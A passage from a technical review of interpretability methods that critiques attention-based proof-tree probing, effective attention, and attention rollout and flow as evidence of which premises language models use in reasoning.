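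The *MechanisticProbe* code treats every unit of text as a statement except the line that gives the answer. The "useless statements" that the classifier had to reject are therefore the question and its four answer options, which the code repeats at the end of the prompt as the actual question. The classifier only had to distinguish science facts from a word-for-word copy of the question. Trained attention very plausibly treats such a copy differently from other text, whether or not the model can tell a relevant fact from an irrelevant one. The prompt also contains the intermediate conclusions, so LLaMA didn't have to derive them. It still answered only about 56% of the questions correctly, where chance is 25%.

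### Height or sentence type

Height scores on ProofWriter stayed high where selection scores fell sharply. The high scores don't by themselves show that the model makes the inference in order, because the statements at the two heights differ in nearly every other way too. The main analysis stops at depth 1, where each proof applies one rule to one or more facts, so every useful fact has height 0 and every useful rule has height 1. A classifier that only distinguished facts like "Anne is kind" from rules like "If Anne is kind then Anne is calm" would get every height right without any information about the inference.

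There are several ways to tell rules from facts using the attention weights. Rules contain "if" and "then", which a trained model may well treat in a characteristic way. Rules are also longer than facts, which affects the mean attention over their tokens. Finally, the released code places all the facts before all the rules when it collects attention, so a statement's position also indicates its type.

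Cues in the layout or wording of a prompt can be enough for the classifier to succeed. With only two statements in the prompt, it got every height right for both LLaMA and the randomly initialised model. A network with random weights can't reason, so the classifier must have relied on such cues. The normalised score in this case is zero divided by zero, although it is listed as 100 in the paper's table.

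With four or more statements, the random model's F1 for height drops to between 44 and 55, roughly what guessing would give. Hou and colleagues' baseline therefore excludes layout cues in those cases, but only the cues that show up in random attention. A trained model has learned to treat conditional sentences differently from plain ones, and this difference would raise the height score even if the model ignored both statements when it answered.

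Their baseline randomises the model. They call it a control task and credit the idea to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, but Hewitt and Liang keep the trained model and replace the labels with random ones that only the classifier can learn. The classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the classifier found the intended property or something spurious (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The two methods guard against different errors, and neither would catch a confusion between height and sentence type.

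*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) comes closer with a more recent control. It trained a second version of each classifier on real labels shuffled among hidden states from the same position, to test whether the originals succeeded merely by recognising where in a chain of reasoning a state came from. All 50 original classifiers did better than their shuffled counterparts, so they had picked up more than position.

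The equivalent for ProofWriter would be to shuffle heights among statements of the same type. At depth 1 this changes nothing, because all the useful facts have one height and all the useful rules have the other, so the data can't separate the two explanations. A different check would be to train the classifier to distinguish facts from rules among the distractors only. If it did as well there as on the gold premises, the height score would not be evidence about the proof. Hou and colleagues don't report this comparison.

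Deeper proofs would help because they contain rules at different heights, so height would mean more than sentence type. Hou and colleagues excluded them from ProofWriter because the order of the inference steps is ambiguous. Suppose that Erin is cold, that cold people are rough, and that rough people are white. The gold proof starts from Erin and applies the rules in turn, but a model could also combine the rules first, conclude that cold people are white, and then apply that to Erin. Both orders use the same premises, and we can't know in advance which one the model follows. Stopping at depth 1 avoided this ambiguity and kept about 70% of the data. ARC does include trees of depth 2, and the height scores there were lower, at 61.73 for depth 1 and 53.40 for depth 2.

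### Correct answers as evidence

The answers in ProofWriter do not seem to have required the premises, so a model that answers correctly and whose attention matches the gold proof may not have used that proof to reach its answer.

The experiments use the closed-world version of the dataset, in which unprovable statements count as false. Tafjord and colleagues define this version to have no negated facts and no rules with negative conclusions, so a proof from the stated premises always establishes a positive statement. The answer is true if the question is that statement ("Anne is calm") and false if it is the negation ("Anne is not calm"). The released code discards questions without a proof, which would break this pattern, along with every proof that relies on something being unprovable. A model can therefore answer all the remaining questions by checking whether they contain the word "not".

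Fine-tuning on such data would reward this shortcut, and the shortcut would produce the 100% accuracy that Hou and colleagues report at every number of statements and every proof depth they list. LLaMA may not have taken the shortcut. Running the model without the premises would show how much it relied on them, but Hou and colleagues don't report such a run. Without one, we can't rule out that the fine-tuned model gave perfect answers and yielded a well-decoded tree without using the premises. The few-shot model is harder to judge. Its accuracy fell as the prompt grew, which could mean that it was using the premises or merely that long prompts interfered with its performance.

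The tree and the answer also come from different runs. The released code measures accuracy on the sentences in their original order, then collects attention from a second prompt with the facts first. In the few-shot setting, it also draws new worked examples for the second prompt. The appeal of using attention was that the weights come from the same run as the answer, which isn't the case here.

Hou and colleagues offer evidence linking the scores to performance. They drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems and computed few-shot LLaMA's accuracy and both scores for each sample. Across samples, accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score but only 0.27 with the selection score. Longer prompts could lower both accuracy and the height score, but this is probably not the main reason for their correlation, since longer prompts lower the selection score even more and the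 two scores were practically uncorrelated with each other.

The correlation of 0.71 is strong enough to take seriously, but it is a problem for a claim about premises because it involves the score that sentence type can explain. The score for finding the right premises has a weaker correlation, explaining about 7% of the variation in accuracy. Both figures describe samples of problems, so they don't show that the model is more reliable on a particular problem whose tree looks right.

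In a further test, Hou and colleagues took each problem, negated one statement that the proof did not need by wrapping it in "That ... is false", and measured the change in accuracy. Accuracy fell by about 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by about 4% where it was high. They conclude that the model is more robust when its attention encodes the tree. This replacement test measures whether irrelevant text disturbs the answer, but our question is whether the answer depends on the gold premises. Also, the loop in the released code that should search for an unneeded statement never runs, so the code always negates the first sentence, even when the proof needs it.

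### The pruning test

Hou and colleagues recognise, citing earlier work, that a model may encode information without using it. To address this, they removed attention heads from fine-tuned GPT-2 and measured its accuracy.

They sorted the model's 144 heads by what each one attends to. For every head, they averaged the last token's attention over the test lists, once by the size rank of the numbers and once by their position in the list. They then computed the entropy of each average, which is low when attention concentrates on a few ranks or positions and high when it is spread evenly. For example, a head with low size entropy might attend mostly to the smallest number, wherever it appears, while a head with low position entropy might attend mostly to the fifth number, whatever its size. Since the lists were random, no head could have low entropy on both measures, and most heads clearly had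 low entropy on one.

Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest size entropy sharply reduced accuracy. Removing the 40% with the lowest position entropy hardly affected it, and for k = 1 the model stayed accurate even when 90% were removed. The probe's scores depend on the heads with low size entropy and not on those with low position entropy, so Hou and colleagues argue that the scores and the accuracy are causally related, and that the model reasons along the tree.

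The experiment establishes causally that GPT-2 relies on heads that track size, which rules out that the patterns in those heads have no effect. But any sensible way to find the k-th smallest number needs to track size. A model might count how many numbers are smaller than each candidate, without ever singling out the k smallest as a group, and removing the size heads would ruin that procedure too. The test is therefore evidence that the model uses size rather than position, but it doesn't support this tree over other procedures that use size.

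The number task also shows that a proof tree can differ greatly from the set of premises a model uses. For the list 7, 3, 9, 5, the second smallest number is 5, and the gold tree contains 3 and 5. Changing the 9 to a 4 changes the answer to 4, so a model that solves the task must take account of the 9, which isn't in the tree. Changing the 3 to a 2 doesn't change the answer, although the 3 is in the tree. The gold tree here describes one plausible procedure but is a poor list of the inputs on which the answer depends.

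Brinkmann and colleagues studied a similar question by identifying what individual heads do in a path-finding transformer. Heads that they call deduction heads copy information to move one level up the tree, and the network climbs one level per layer. Because this account specifies what each part contributes, researchers can use it to predict what should go wrong when they alter that part. They cannot make such a prediction from a decoded height. Hoveyda (2025), in an overview of research on how models reason, accordingly groups the work of Hou and colleagues with observational rather than interventional techniques.

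Hou and colleagues ran the pruning test only on GPT-2 and the number task, so the result can't be assumed to hold for LLaMA. For the two language tasks, the evidence that the model follows the tree comes from the classifier, the correlations and the negated statements. At one point they write that language models do reason "mechanistically", but in the conclusion they write only that models may. They say the main limitation is that the tasks are simple. The method also requires a single-token answer, so it doesn't cover problems that models solve by writing out a chain of thought.

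## Premises that reach the answer through other tokens

Hou and colleagues discard the attention that a rule's tokens give to a fact, but a transformer can bring a fact to the answer through exactly that attention. Suppose that a two-layer model reads Anne's prompt. In layer 1, the last word of the rule, "calm", gives a weight α to "kind", the last word of the fact. Call the vector at "kind" $x_F$ and the vector at "calm" $x_R$. Leaving out normalisation, the feed-forward networks and whatever comes from other positions, layer 1 turns the vector at "calm" into

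$$x'_R = x_R + \alpha\, f_1(x_F)$$

In layer 2, the question mark gives a weight β to "calm" and receives

$$\beta f_2(x'_R) = \beta f_2(x_R) + \alpha\beta\, f_2(f_1(x_F))$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the linear maps that the two heads apply to the vectors they read. The last term comes from the fact, so the answer may depend on "Anne is kind" even if the question mark gives it practically no attention in either layer. A tree built from the answer position's attention would contain only the rule.

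This spread of information between positions is called mixing, and its direction depends on the order of the premises in the prompt. If the rule came before the fact, the causal mask would keep information about the fact out of the rule's positions, but the fact's positions could take in information about the rule. The question mark might then attend only to the fact, and the tree for the same inference would omit the rule.

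Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. For each position, they computed how strongly its vector responds to a tiny change in each input token, and what share of the total response comes from the position's own token. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. Their sentence pairs averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still about six times an equal share. In the last two layers, however, another token contributed more than the position's own at 30% of positions.

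They also found that the input token at a position can usually be identified from that position's vector in the last layer. After a learned linear transformation, the vector was closest to the correct input token, out of all those in the same text, 93% of the time. The two results are compatible, since a vector can identify the word at its position and still hold a lot of information about other words. This makes attention maps easy to misread. A column labelled "calm" does correspond to that word, but a head that attends to it in layer 2 may be taking in information from the premise "Anne is kind".

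Most of the mixing was local, and the nearest neighbours contributed most at every depth. This is mildly reassuring for proof trees whose nodes are whole statements, because mixing among the words of one statement does no harm there. But the result is an average over ordinary sentences, so it is weak evidence about prompts in which a model has to connect a fact with a rule.

### A rule that arrives through the question

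Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, traced such a connection in Gemma-2-9B. Each problem has two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", followed by three facts, such as that A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is the truth value of C. After four worked examples, the model has to write a short proof that starts with the deciding fact, so its first word should be "A". The answer position is the colon after "Answer". Getting this letter right requires identifying which rule the question concerns, which facts bear on that rule, and which of those facts is true. Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs for about 83% of the problems with "or".

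To find the heads responsible, Hong and colleagues changed the C in the question to E, for which the proof starts with "D". They then ran the original prompt again, replacing one head's output at a time with its output from the altered prompt, a technique called activation patching. A head matters if this swap raises the probability of "D" relative to "A". They identified 13 such heads, all between layers 19 and 30, and sorted them into four kinds. The table gives the attention shares for one representative head of each kind.

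| Kind of head | Number | Attends from | Attends mainly to | Share of attention | Score without this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | the C in the question | the conclusion of the rule about C | over 85% | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | 3 | the answer position | the C in the question | about 50% | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | 4 | the answer position | the correct fact | about 60% | 0.17 |
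| Decision | 2 | the answer position | the letter A | about 80% | −1.11 |

The last column comes from a test of whether the 13 heads are enough. Hong and colleagues let these heads run normally on the original prompt and froze all other heads to their outputs for the altered one. A score of 1 means that the model prefers "A" to "D" as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means that it prefers "D" just as strongly. All 13 heads together scored 0.94. When the researchers also froze any one kind of head among the 13, the preference for "A" mostly vanished or reversed. So the rule-locating heads are as necessary as the decision heads, although they act mainly at the C in the question rather than at the answer position.

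The heads at the answer position attend to the C in the question, to "A is true" and to the letter A. A tree built from that position alone would include "A is true" but miss the step in which the model looks up "A or B implies C", because the rule's content reaches the answer position through the C in the question, which isn't part of any premise.

*A Implies B* complicates this a little by reporting in its appendix that the decision heads attend to the letter A in the rules as well as in the facts. Under a loose criterion, that might count as attention to the rule. But these heads are in layers 28 and 30, after the fact-processing heads, and they seem to select the letter to write, while the rule look-up starts in layer 19. In Mistral-7B, which has a similar circuit, one rule-locating head also attends to the rule from the answer position, though less consistently, so the rule would be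 easier to find in that model.

Gemma-2-9B finds the rule first and uses it to select the fact, so someone who assumed that earlier layers correspond to lower nodes in a proof tree would get the tree upside down.

The rule-moving heads also show that attention weights can reveal little about what information a head moves. When Hong and colleagues replaced only the value vectors of the main rule-moving head with those from the altered prompt, the effect was large, but replacing its queries or its keys had little effect. The head attends to the question's variable in much the same way whether that variable is C or E, but it moves information about a different rule in each case, so comparing its attention weights would not reveal the difference.

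The percentages are also higher than the raw weights, because Hong and colleagues divide by the attention that a head gives to the current problem, excluding the worked examples. If a head gave 90% of its attention to the examples and 8.5% to the rule's conclusion, they would report 85%. This is a sensible way to measure which parts of the problem a head attends to. But a method that builds trees from raw attention would average the 8.5% with the weights from heads that do something else, and then use the result.

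Hou and colleagues' method for LLaMA would do better on this circuit than their method for GPT-2. The LLaMA method counts attention from any token of the question, so it would include the weight from the question's C to the rule.

The most extreme case in *A Implies B* is a three-layer transformer that Hong and colleagues trained on longer versions of the task. When the question concerned the chain of rules without "and" or "or", the last layer's heads gave over 90% of their attention to the question's variable, so a tree built from that layer's attention would contain no premises. A linear classifier could already predict the first letter of the answer from the vector at that variable with 97% accuracy.

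### Mixing before the question

Hong and colleagues call the large models' reasoning "lazy", meaning that the circuit mostly becomes active once the question has named a variable. Their main experiment works well for finding the steps that depend on the question, but it can't detect whether the model combines information from different premises before the question. The two prompts differ only in the question's variable, and the causal mask makes every vector before that variable the same in both runs, so swapping these vectors changes nothing, whatever they contain.

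It seems likely that earlier layers have already mixed some information between the rule's tokens. The rule-locating head reads the C at the end of the rule, but the question already contains the letter C. If the look-up helps the model find A, the vector at that C presumably also holds information about the rest of the rule. Hong and colleagues don't analyse how that information got there, but they acknowledge that lower layers may have processed the rules and facts considerably.

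Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed a fact in the prompt but not the question. One prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. They made B true, which flips the answer, then restored the original vector at one position in one layer and measured how far the answer recovered. In Qwen3-8B, the restoration worked at the fact's truth value in the early layers, at the last token of the definition in the middle layers, and at the last token of the question in the late layers. Information about the fact had moved into the definition and from there to the question, as in the two-layer example with Anne. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

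This is compatible with the account of Gemma-2-9B, because the prompts used there put the rules before the facts, so a rule's positions could not receive information from the facts. When Chen, Yan and colleagues put the definition first, its positions could no longer carry the changed fact either, and the effect appeared only at the facts and the question.

Their results cover only problems that a model answered correctly both before and after the change, which were 75% of problems for Qwen3-8B but only 38% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also found that on harder problems, such as those with two steps, the fact's own tokens still influenced the answer in late layers. A premise can therefore reach the answer both indirectly and more directly in the same run, and low attention on one route doesn't mean that the other is unused. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*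 describes a similar division of roles in Llama-3.1-8B, where heads that read facts are mostly in earlier layers than heads that select a premise.

### One token for several premises

Brinkmann and colleagues studied a path-finding transformer small enough for researchers to trace information through all six of its layers, each of which has one attention head. The prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree, each as an upper node followed by a lower one, and then gives a goal and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Each edge serves as a premise, because the path follows from the edges as "Anne is calm" follows from the fact and the rule.

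To check that layer 1 copies the upper node of each edge into the position of the lower node, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the whole edge from the vector at the lower node's position. Its F1 rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it, so after layer 1 the vector at a single token's position encodes the whole edge, which is one premise. At the upper node's position, F1 rose only to 0.19, because the causal mask hides the lower node from that position.

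The deduction heads depend on this copying. The final position starts with the goal G. A deduction head attends to the G in the edge where G is the lower node, and retrieves the upper node stored there. The next layer does the same with the node just retrieved. In an attention map labelled with the words of the prompt, the model would appear to attend to the goal, then to the goal's parent, and so on. At each step, the label names the node that the final position already has rather than the node that the head is retrieving.

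The evidence for this account is unusually good. If the head in a given layer only supplies the node a certain number of steps above the goal, then swapping in its output from any other tree with the same node there should not affect the model's performance. Brinkmann and colleagues made these swaps, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps, the longest that the five layers after the first can follow.

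On longer paths, the model uses positions whose own content it doesn't need, such as commas or tokens whose information has already moved to other positions. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. At each one, the model climbs the tree from a particular node, in parallel with its climb at the final position, and it can later copy the resulting piece of path to the final position. The starting node depends mainly on the register token's place in the prompt and is set before the goal appears in the prompt. After layer 4, a linear classifier could read the stored pieces with an F1 of about 0.93.

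If the final position attends to a comma, it may therefore be collecting information about several edges elsewhere in the prompt. Ignoring punctuation would miss all of them, and assigning each comma to the nearest edge would identify the wrong one. Hong and colleagues face a milder version of this problem with Mistral-7B. They count attention to the full stop after a rule as attention to the rule, because language models tend to store information about the preceding sentence in such tokens. That is probably right most of the time, but the path-finding model shows that a punctuation mark can also hold information from much further away.

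The path-finding model isn't a language model, and the analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. But Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) found similar merging in five-layer models trained on other graph problems (*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*).

### What effective attention removes

Even if no mixing had taken place, different attention weights might give a head the same output. Suppose a head attends to three premises whose transformed values $f(x_j)$ are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The second premise gets the most attention in the first case and the least in the second, but later layers receive the same output from the head in both cases.

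Real value vectors have many dimensions, which makes such coincidences harder to produce, but long texts have more tokens than a head has dimensions. Brunner and colleagues write the head's output as $AT$, where $A$ is the matrix of attention weights and the rows of $T$ are the vectors $f(x_j)$. If the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions (64 in BERT), some rows of $T$ are combinations of others. There are then non-zero matrices $\tilde{A}$ with

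$$\tilde{A}T = 0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (A + \tilde{A})\,T = AT$$

If there are at least two more tokens than dimensions, we can generally choose $\tilde{A}$ so that the new weights are still positive and sum to one. The weights are then not "identifiable", because the output doesn't determine them. Unlike the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace searched for, these new weights leave the output exactly the same.

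Effective attention is what remains of $A$ after subtracting its projection onto the set of all weightings that $T$ maps to zero. The part removed contributes nothing to the head's output. In the example with three premises, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers don't sum to one, and in general some can be negative. The third premise ranks first because its value is the largest, although neither set of weights put it alone at the top. Effective attention removes the ambiguity between the two sets of weights, but it doesn't recover the "true" weights, and its ranking is hard to interpret as a ranking of premises.

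In BERT, the main effect is on tokens with little content. Brunner and colleagues reported that the middle layers' strong attention to the marker that separates two sentences disappeared, and that attention to the marker at the start of the text also disappeared in a single example. Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated the comparison on five language tasks in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. They confirmed that the separator and punctuation lose weight, which goes to content words in most tasks, but found no such drop for the marker at the start.

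Kobayashi and colleagues point out that effective and raw attention are identical when the input is short, so the distinction matters little for Anne's prompt, which has only about 20 tokens. It could matter for Hou and colleagues' work, because LLaMA-7B's heads have 128 dimensions and a prompt with four worked examples is easily longer than 128 tokens.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. The scores before the softmax come from queries and keys of limited size, which restricts the patterns that a head can produce. For each film review in a sample, they constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices, none of which the head could have produced. They claim that alternatives are much rarer than the proof suggests, but not that the weights are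 always unique. The correction seems fair, and it resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about weights that a model might never produce.

Mixing is the more serious of the two problems for proof trees. Effective attention still assigns weights to positions, so it can't separate the rule from the fact if the position of "calm" holds both.

### Reading every position, layer by layer

A defender of attention can reply that the indirect routes also consist of attention. In the two-layer example, we can identify both premises from the weight α from the rule to the fact and the weight β from the question mark to the rule. In Gemma-2-9B, we find the rule once we also look at what the question's C attends to. On this view, the mistake was to read only the last row of the attention matrix.

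The path-finding model supports the reply. Its heads give nearly all their attention to one position at a time, so Brinkmann and colleagues could trace the attention back through the layers and predict which piece of path each register token should hold. They used these predictions as labels for their classifier, which reached an F1 of 0.93. That score would be hard to explain if the routes they traced were mostly wrong.

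But the reading assumes that each head passes on what the previous one delivered. The fact's contribution in the two-layer example is $\alpha\beta f_2(f_1(x_F))$, which can be close to zero even when α and β are both large. This happens if the head in layer 2 reads the rule's own content from the vector at "calm" and ignores the part that came from the fact, and the weights don't show whether it does. Brinkmann and colleagues could rule this out because they also had the classifiers and the substitutions.

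Their model is also easier to trace because it has one head per layer and its attention is nearly all-or-nothing. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, a fact can pass through a single intermediate position by 122,880 different pairs of heads. Most of these routes will carry at least a little attention, and there are too many to inspect one by one. Attention rollout combines them by multiplying attention weights, but it still assumes that each layer passes on what the previous one delivered.

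Finally, a route can exist without affecting the answer. The model starts tracing paths up the tree at the register tokens before the goal is known, so a layer-by-layer reading can find pieces of path there whether or not they affect the prediction. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at these tokens with vectors from another tree, the predictions changed substantially on paths longer than five steps but didn't change on paths of up to four steps.

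## Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout and attention flow, which each combine the attention weights of all layers into one score per input token. The question mark's score for "Anne is kind" can therefore include information that reached the question mark through the rule. Both methods did fairly well on a small encoder, which is a transformer without a causal mask. In decoders, the transformers that generate text, the scores depend mostly on a token's position in the prompt.

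### Proportions and capacities

Both methods treat the transformer as a network with one point for each position at each layer, and a link wherever one position attends to another. The attention weights, averaged over heads, determine how strong the links are. A position also keeps its own vector through the residual stream, which the attention weights leave out. Abnar and Zuidema therefore add the identity matrix $I$, which links every position to itself, and halve the sum so that each row still adds up to one:

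$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

Here $W_l$ contains the averaged attention weights of layer *l*. The factor of one half reflects the assumption that attention and the residual stream contribute equally in every layer.

Rollout multiplies these matrices:

$$\tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The answer position's row in $\tilde{A}$ gives each input token's share. To calculate a share, rollout multiplies the link strengths along each route from the token to the answer position, then adds up the products. Suppose that in the two-layer example "calm" attends to "kind" with a weight of 0.6, and the question mark then attends to "calm" with a weight of 0.8. Halving these weights gives link strengths of 0.3 and 0.4. Rollout treats these strengths as proportions: 40% of the question mark's vector comes from "calm" and 30% of that came from "kind", so this route contributes 12%.

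Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between the answer position and that token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the route from "kind" carries 0.3. Routes that share a pipe also share its capacity, so we can't just add up what each could carry alone and have to run a maximum-flow algorithm.

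The two methods differ more as the chain of inference gets longer. A link between two different positions is never stronger than 0.5, because the other half of the weight goes to the residual stream. A route with three such links counts for at most 0.125 in rollout but can carry 0.5 in flow. Rollout therefore gives a lower score to a premise that reaches the answer in several steps, even if every step is necessary, unless many routes make up the difference. Flow doesn't have this problem, but Abnar and Zuidema found that it spreads the weight over a set of tokens without distinguishing sharply between them.

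Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. For *d* layers and *n* tokens, Abnar and Zuidema estimate on the order of *d*·*n*² operations for rollout and *d*²·*n*⁴ for flow. Their figure for rollout fits tracing a single position, while multiplying the full matrices takes about *d*·*n*³. Doubling the prompt length multiplies the number of operations for flow by 16.

### Results on encoders

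Abnar and Zuidema trained a transformer with six layers and eight heads to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". The answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distractor, so the task resembles a problem with a single relevant premise. The model got 96% of the cases right.

They measured how much each token mattered by replacing it with a placeholder for unknown words and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared these changes with the attention scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average correlations over 2,000 test sentences for scores traced from each layer back to the input.

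| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods are far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, before much mixing had occurred, already had a correlation of 0.69. The experiment shows that rollout and flow can undo much of the damage that mixing does to the upper layers' attention, but not that they find anything raw first-layer attention would have missed. When Abnar and Zuidema used gradients for the comparison instead, the last-layer gains were smaller, from 0.46 for raw attention to 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

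The individual examples are mixed too. For a phrase with the subject "article" and the distractor "systems", the model answered correctly, but rollout and flow gave relatively high scores to both nouns. A tree built from these scores would include the distractor, and we can't tell from the scores whether the distractor influenced the model.

The gains nearly disappeared on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On 100 sentences, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. An improvement of 0.05 helps little when none of the methods comes close to the right ranking, although gradients may be a worse measure of that ranking than replacing words.

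Rollout did poorly in a larger comparison on encoders. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, masked the tokens that each method scored highest in five text classification datasets and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. It fell less with rollout than with raw attention on four of the five datasets. Flow did better than raw attention on four of the five datasets.

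### The advantage of coming first

Abnar and Zuidema warned that attention rollout and attention flow would both be biased towards the first tokens in a decoder, and advised researchers to correct for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

The bias appears even in a three-token prompt with uniform attention. The first position can attend only to itself, the second gives each of the first two tokens a weight of 1/2, and the third gives each of the three tokens 1/3. If we ignore the residual stream, the last position holds an equal share of every token after one layer, but shares of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 after two. The first token's share grows because the other positions already contained part of it when the last position attended to them in the second layer.

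*Lost in the Middle at Birth* gives the general formula. The 2026 paper shows that, with *n* tokens, *H* layers and uniform attention, the share of token *j* at the last position is

$$\binom{n-1}{j-1}\sum_{m=j}^{n}(-1)^{m-j}\binom{n-j}{m-j}\frac{1}{m^{H}}$$

For the first of three tokens and two layers, this is 1 − 2/4 + 1/9, or 0.61. An untrained transformer has roughly uniform attention because its queries and keys are still unrelated, so the bias is present before training. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a related result for attention that depends on the text. Under a causal mask, the context at every position converges exponentially towards the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the text.

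Adding the residual stream delays this but doesn't prevent it. With rollout's factor of one half, the shares in the three-token prompt are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 after two layers, so the last token has the largest share. After 32 layers, the first token has more than 99.9%.

Hou and colleagues derived a bound that explains why they didn't accumulate attention across layers. Suppose that every position gives the first token a weight of at least ε in each of *L* layers. The part of a position's content that comes from other tokens then shrinks at least by a factor of 1 − ε per layer, so the first token's share is at least

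$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^L$$

For the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, this comes to about 0.28 if ε is 0.01 and 0.97 if ε is 0.1. The bound is therefore a serious problem only if every layer gives the first token substantial weight. As written, the proof assumes that every permitted weight is at least ε, which limits ε to 0.01 in a prompt of 100 tokens, because the last position's 100 weights sum to one. But the proof still holds if only the weights on the first token are at least ε, and these are often much larger than 0.01 in models that use the first token as an attention sink, a token that receives much attention whatever its content.

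The proof also leaves out the residual connection. If we include it as rollout does, ε/2 replaces ε, and the two figures fall to about 0.15 and 0.81. The conclusion is weaker but still holds, since 81% is a lot for one token.

Even if a researcher ignored the first token and ranked the others, a related problem would remain. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) studied transformers that estimate people's age from metabolic measurements. Adding layers made the rows of the rollout matrix more alike, so the scores depended less on which position was attending. In a decoder, the first position's row always gives all its weight to the first token, so if all rows become alike, they can only converge on that token. As they do, the row for Anne's question mark becomes harder to distinguish from its neighbours' rows and so provides less evidence of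 what the question required. Biccari and colleagues therefore treat rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not as a causal explanation.

### Counting routes

None of this establishes how badly rollout and flow perform on real prompts, where trained attention is far from uniform. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) measured this in decoders by replacing tokens, and also explained what results to expect.

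Because of the causal mask, a route can only stay at its position or move right in each layer. For a token at position *s* and an answer position *t*, the number of routes through *L* layers is therefore

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

With 28 layers, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes to it, and a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Jin and colleagues prove that if every link has the same strength *c*, rollout gives each token a score of $c^L N(s,t)$, where $N(s,t)$ is the token's number of routes, and flow gives it *c*(*t* − *s* + 1). The rollout score grows roughly as the distance to the power of *L* − 1, and the flow score grows in proportion to the distance. They also prove that the best single route is equally strong for every token. Equal links are not a realistic model of a decoder, because real attention weights have to sum to one, but they show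 how each method would score tokens if attention contained no information about relevance.

Jin and colleagues give a more direct argument about flow that applies to real weights. Information from a token can only be at that token's position or later ones, so it must reach the answer position through last-layer links from those positions. The combined strength of these links limits the token's flow, and this limit never rises from one token to the next. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow exactly equaled this limit. Each token's score was the sum of the last-layer links from that token and all later ones, which ranks the tokens from first to last regardless of their content.

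Such a score could make Anne's proof tree look right by accident. "Anne is kind" comes first in the prompt, the rule second and "Bob is tall" third, so the two highest-scoring statements would be the ones in the gold proof. If we moved Bob's sentence to the front, it would get the highest score, although the correct answer and its proof would be the same. Hou and colleagues' code places all facts before all rules, so flow would also tend to rank facts above rules there, even if it carried no information about the inference.

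### Rollout and flow against replaced tokens

Jin and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Most prompts were lists of short records mixed with irrelevant prose. In single-hop lookup, the model must find a word's letter in a record such as "river: M". In two-hop lookup, the word's record gives a second word, whose record contains the letter. In first-value recall, each word has two conflicting letters and the model must give the first. They also used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a single word in the paragraph.

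In each prompt, they selected 12 tokens from the relevant records, the other records and the prose. They replaced one token at a time with a random token of the same kind and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed, averaging the size of the change over two different replacements per token. This measure is close to the definition of premise use, but it applies to single tokens rather than whole statements.

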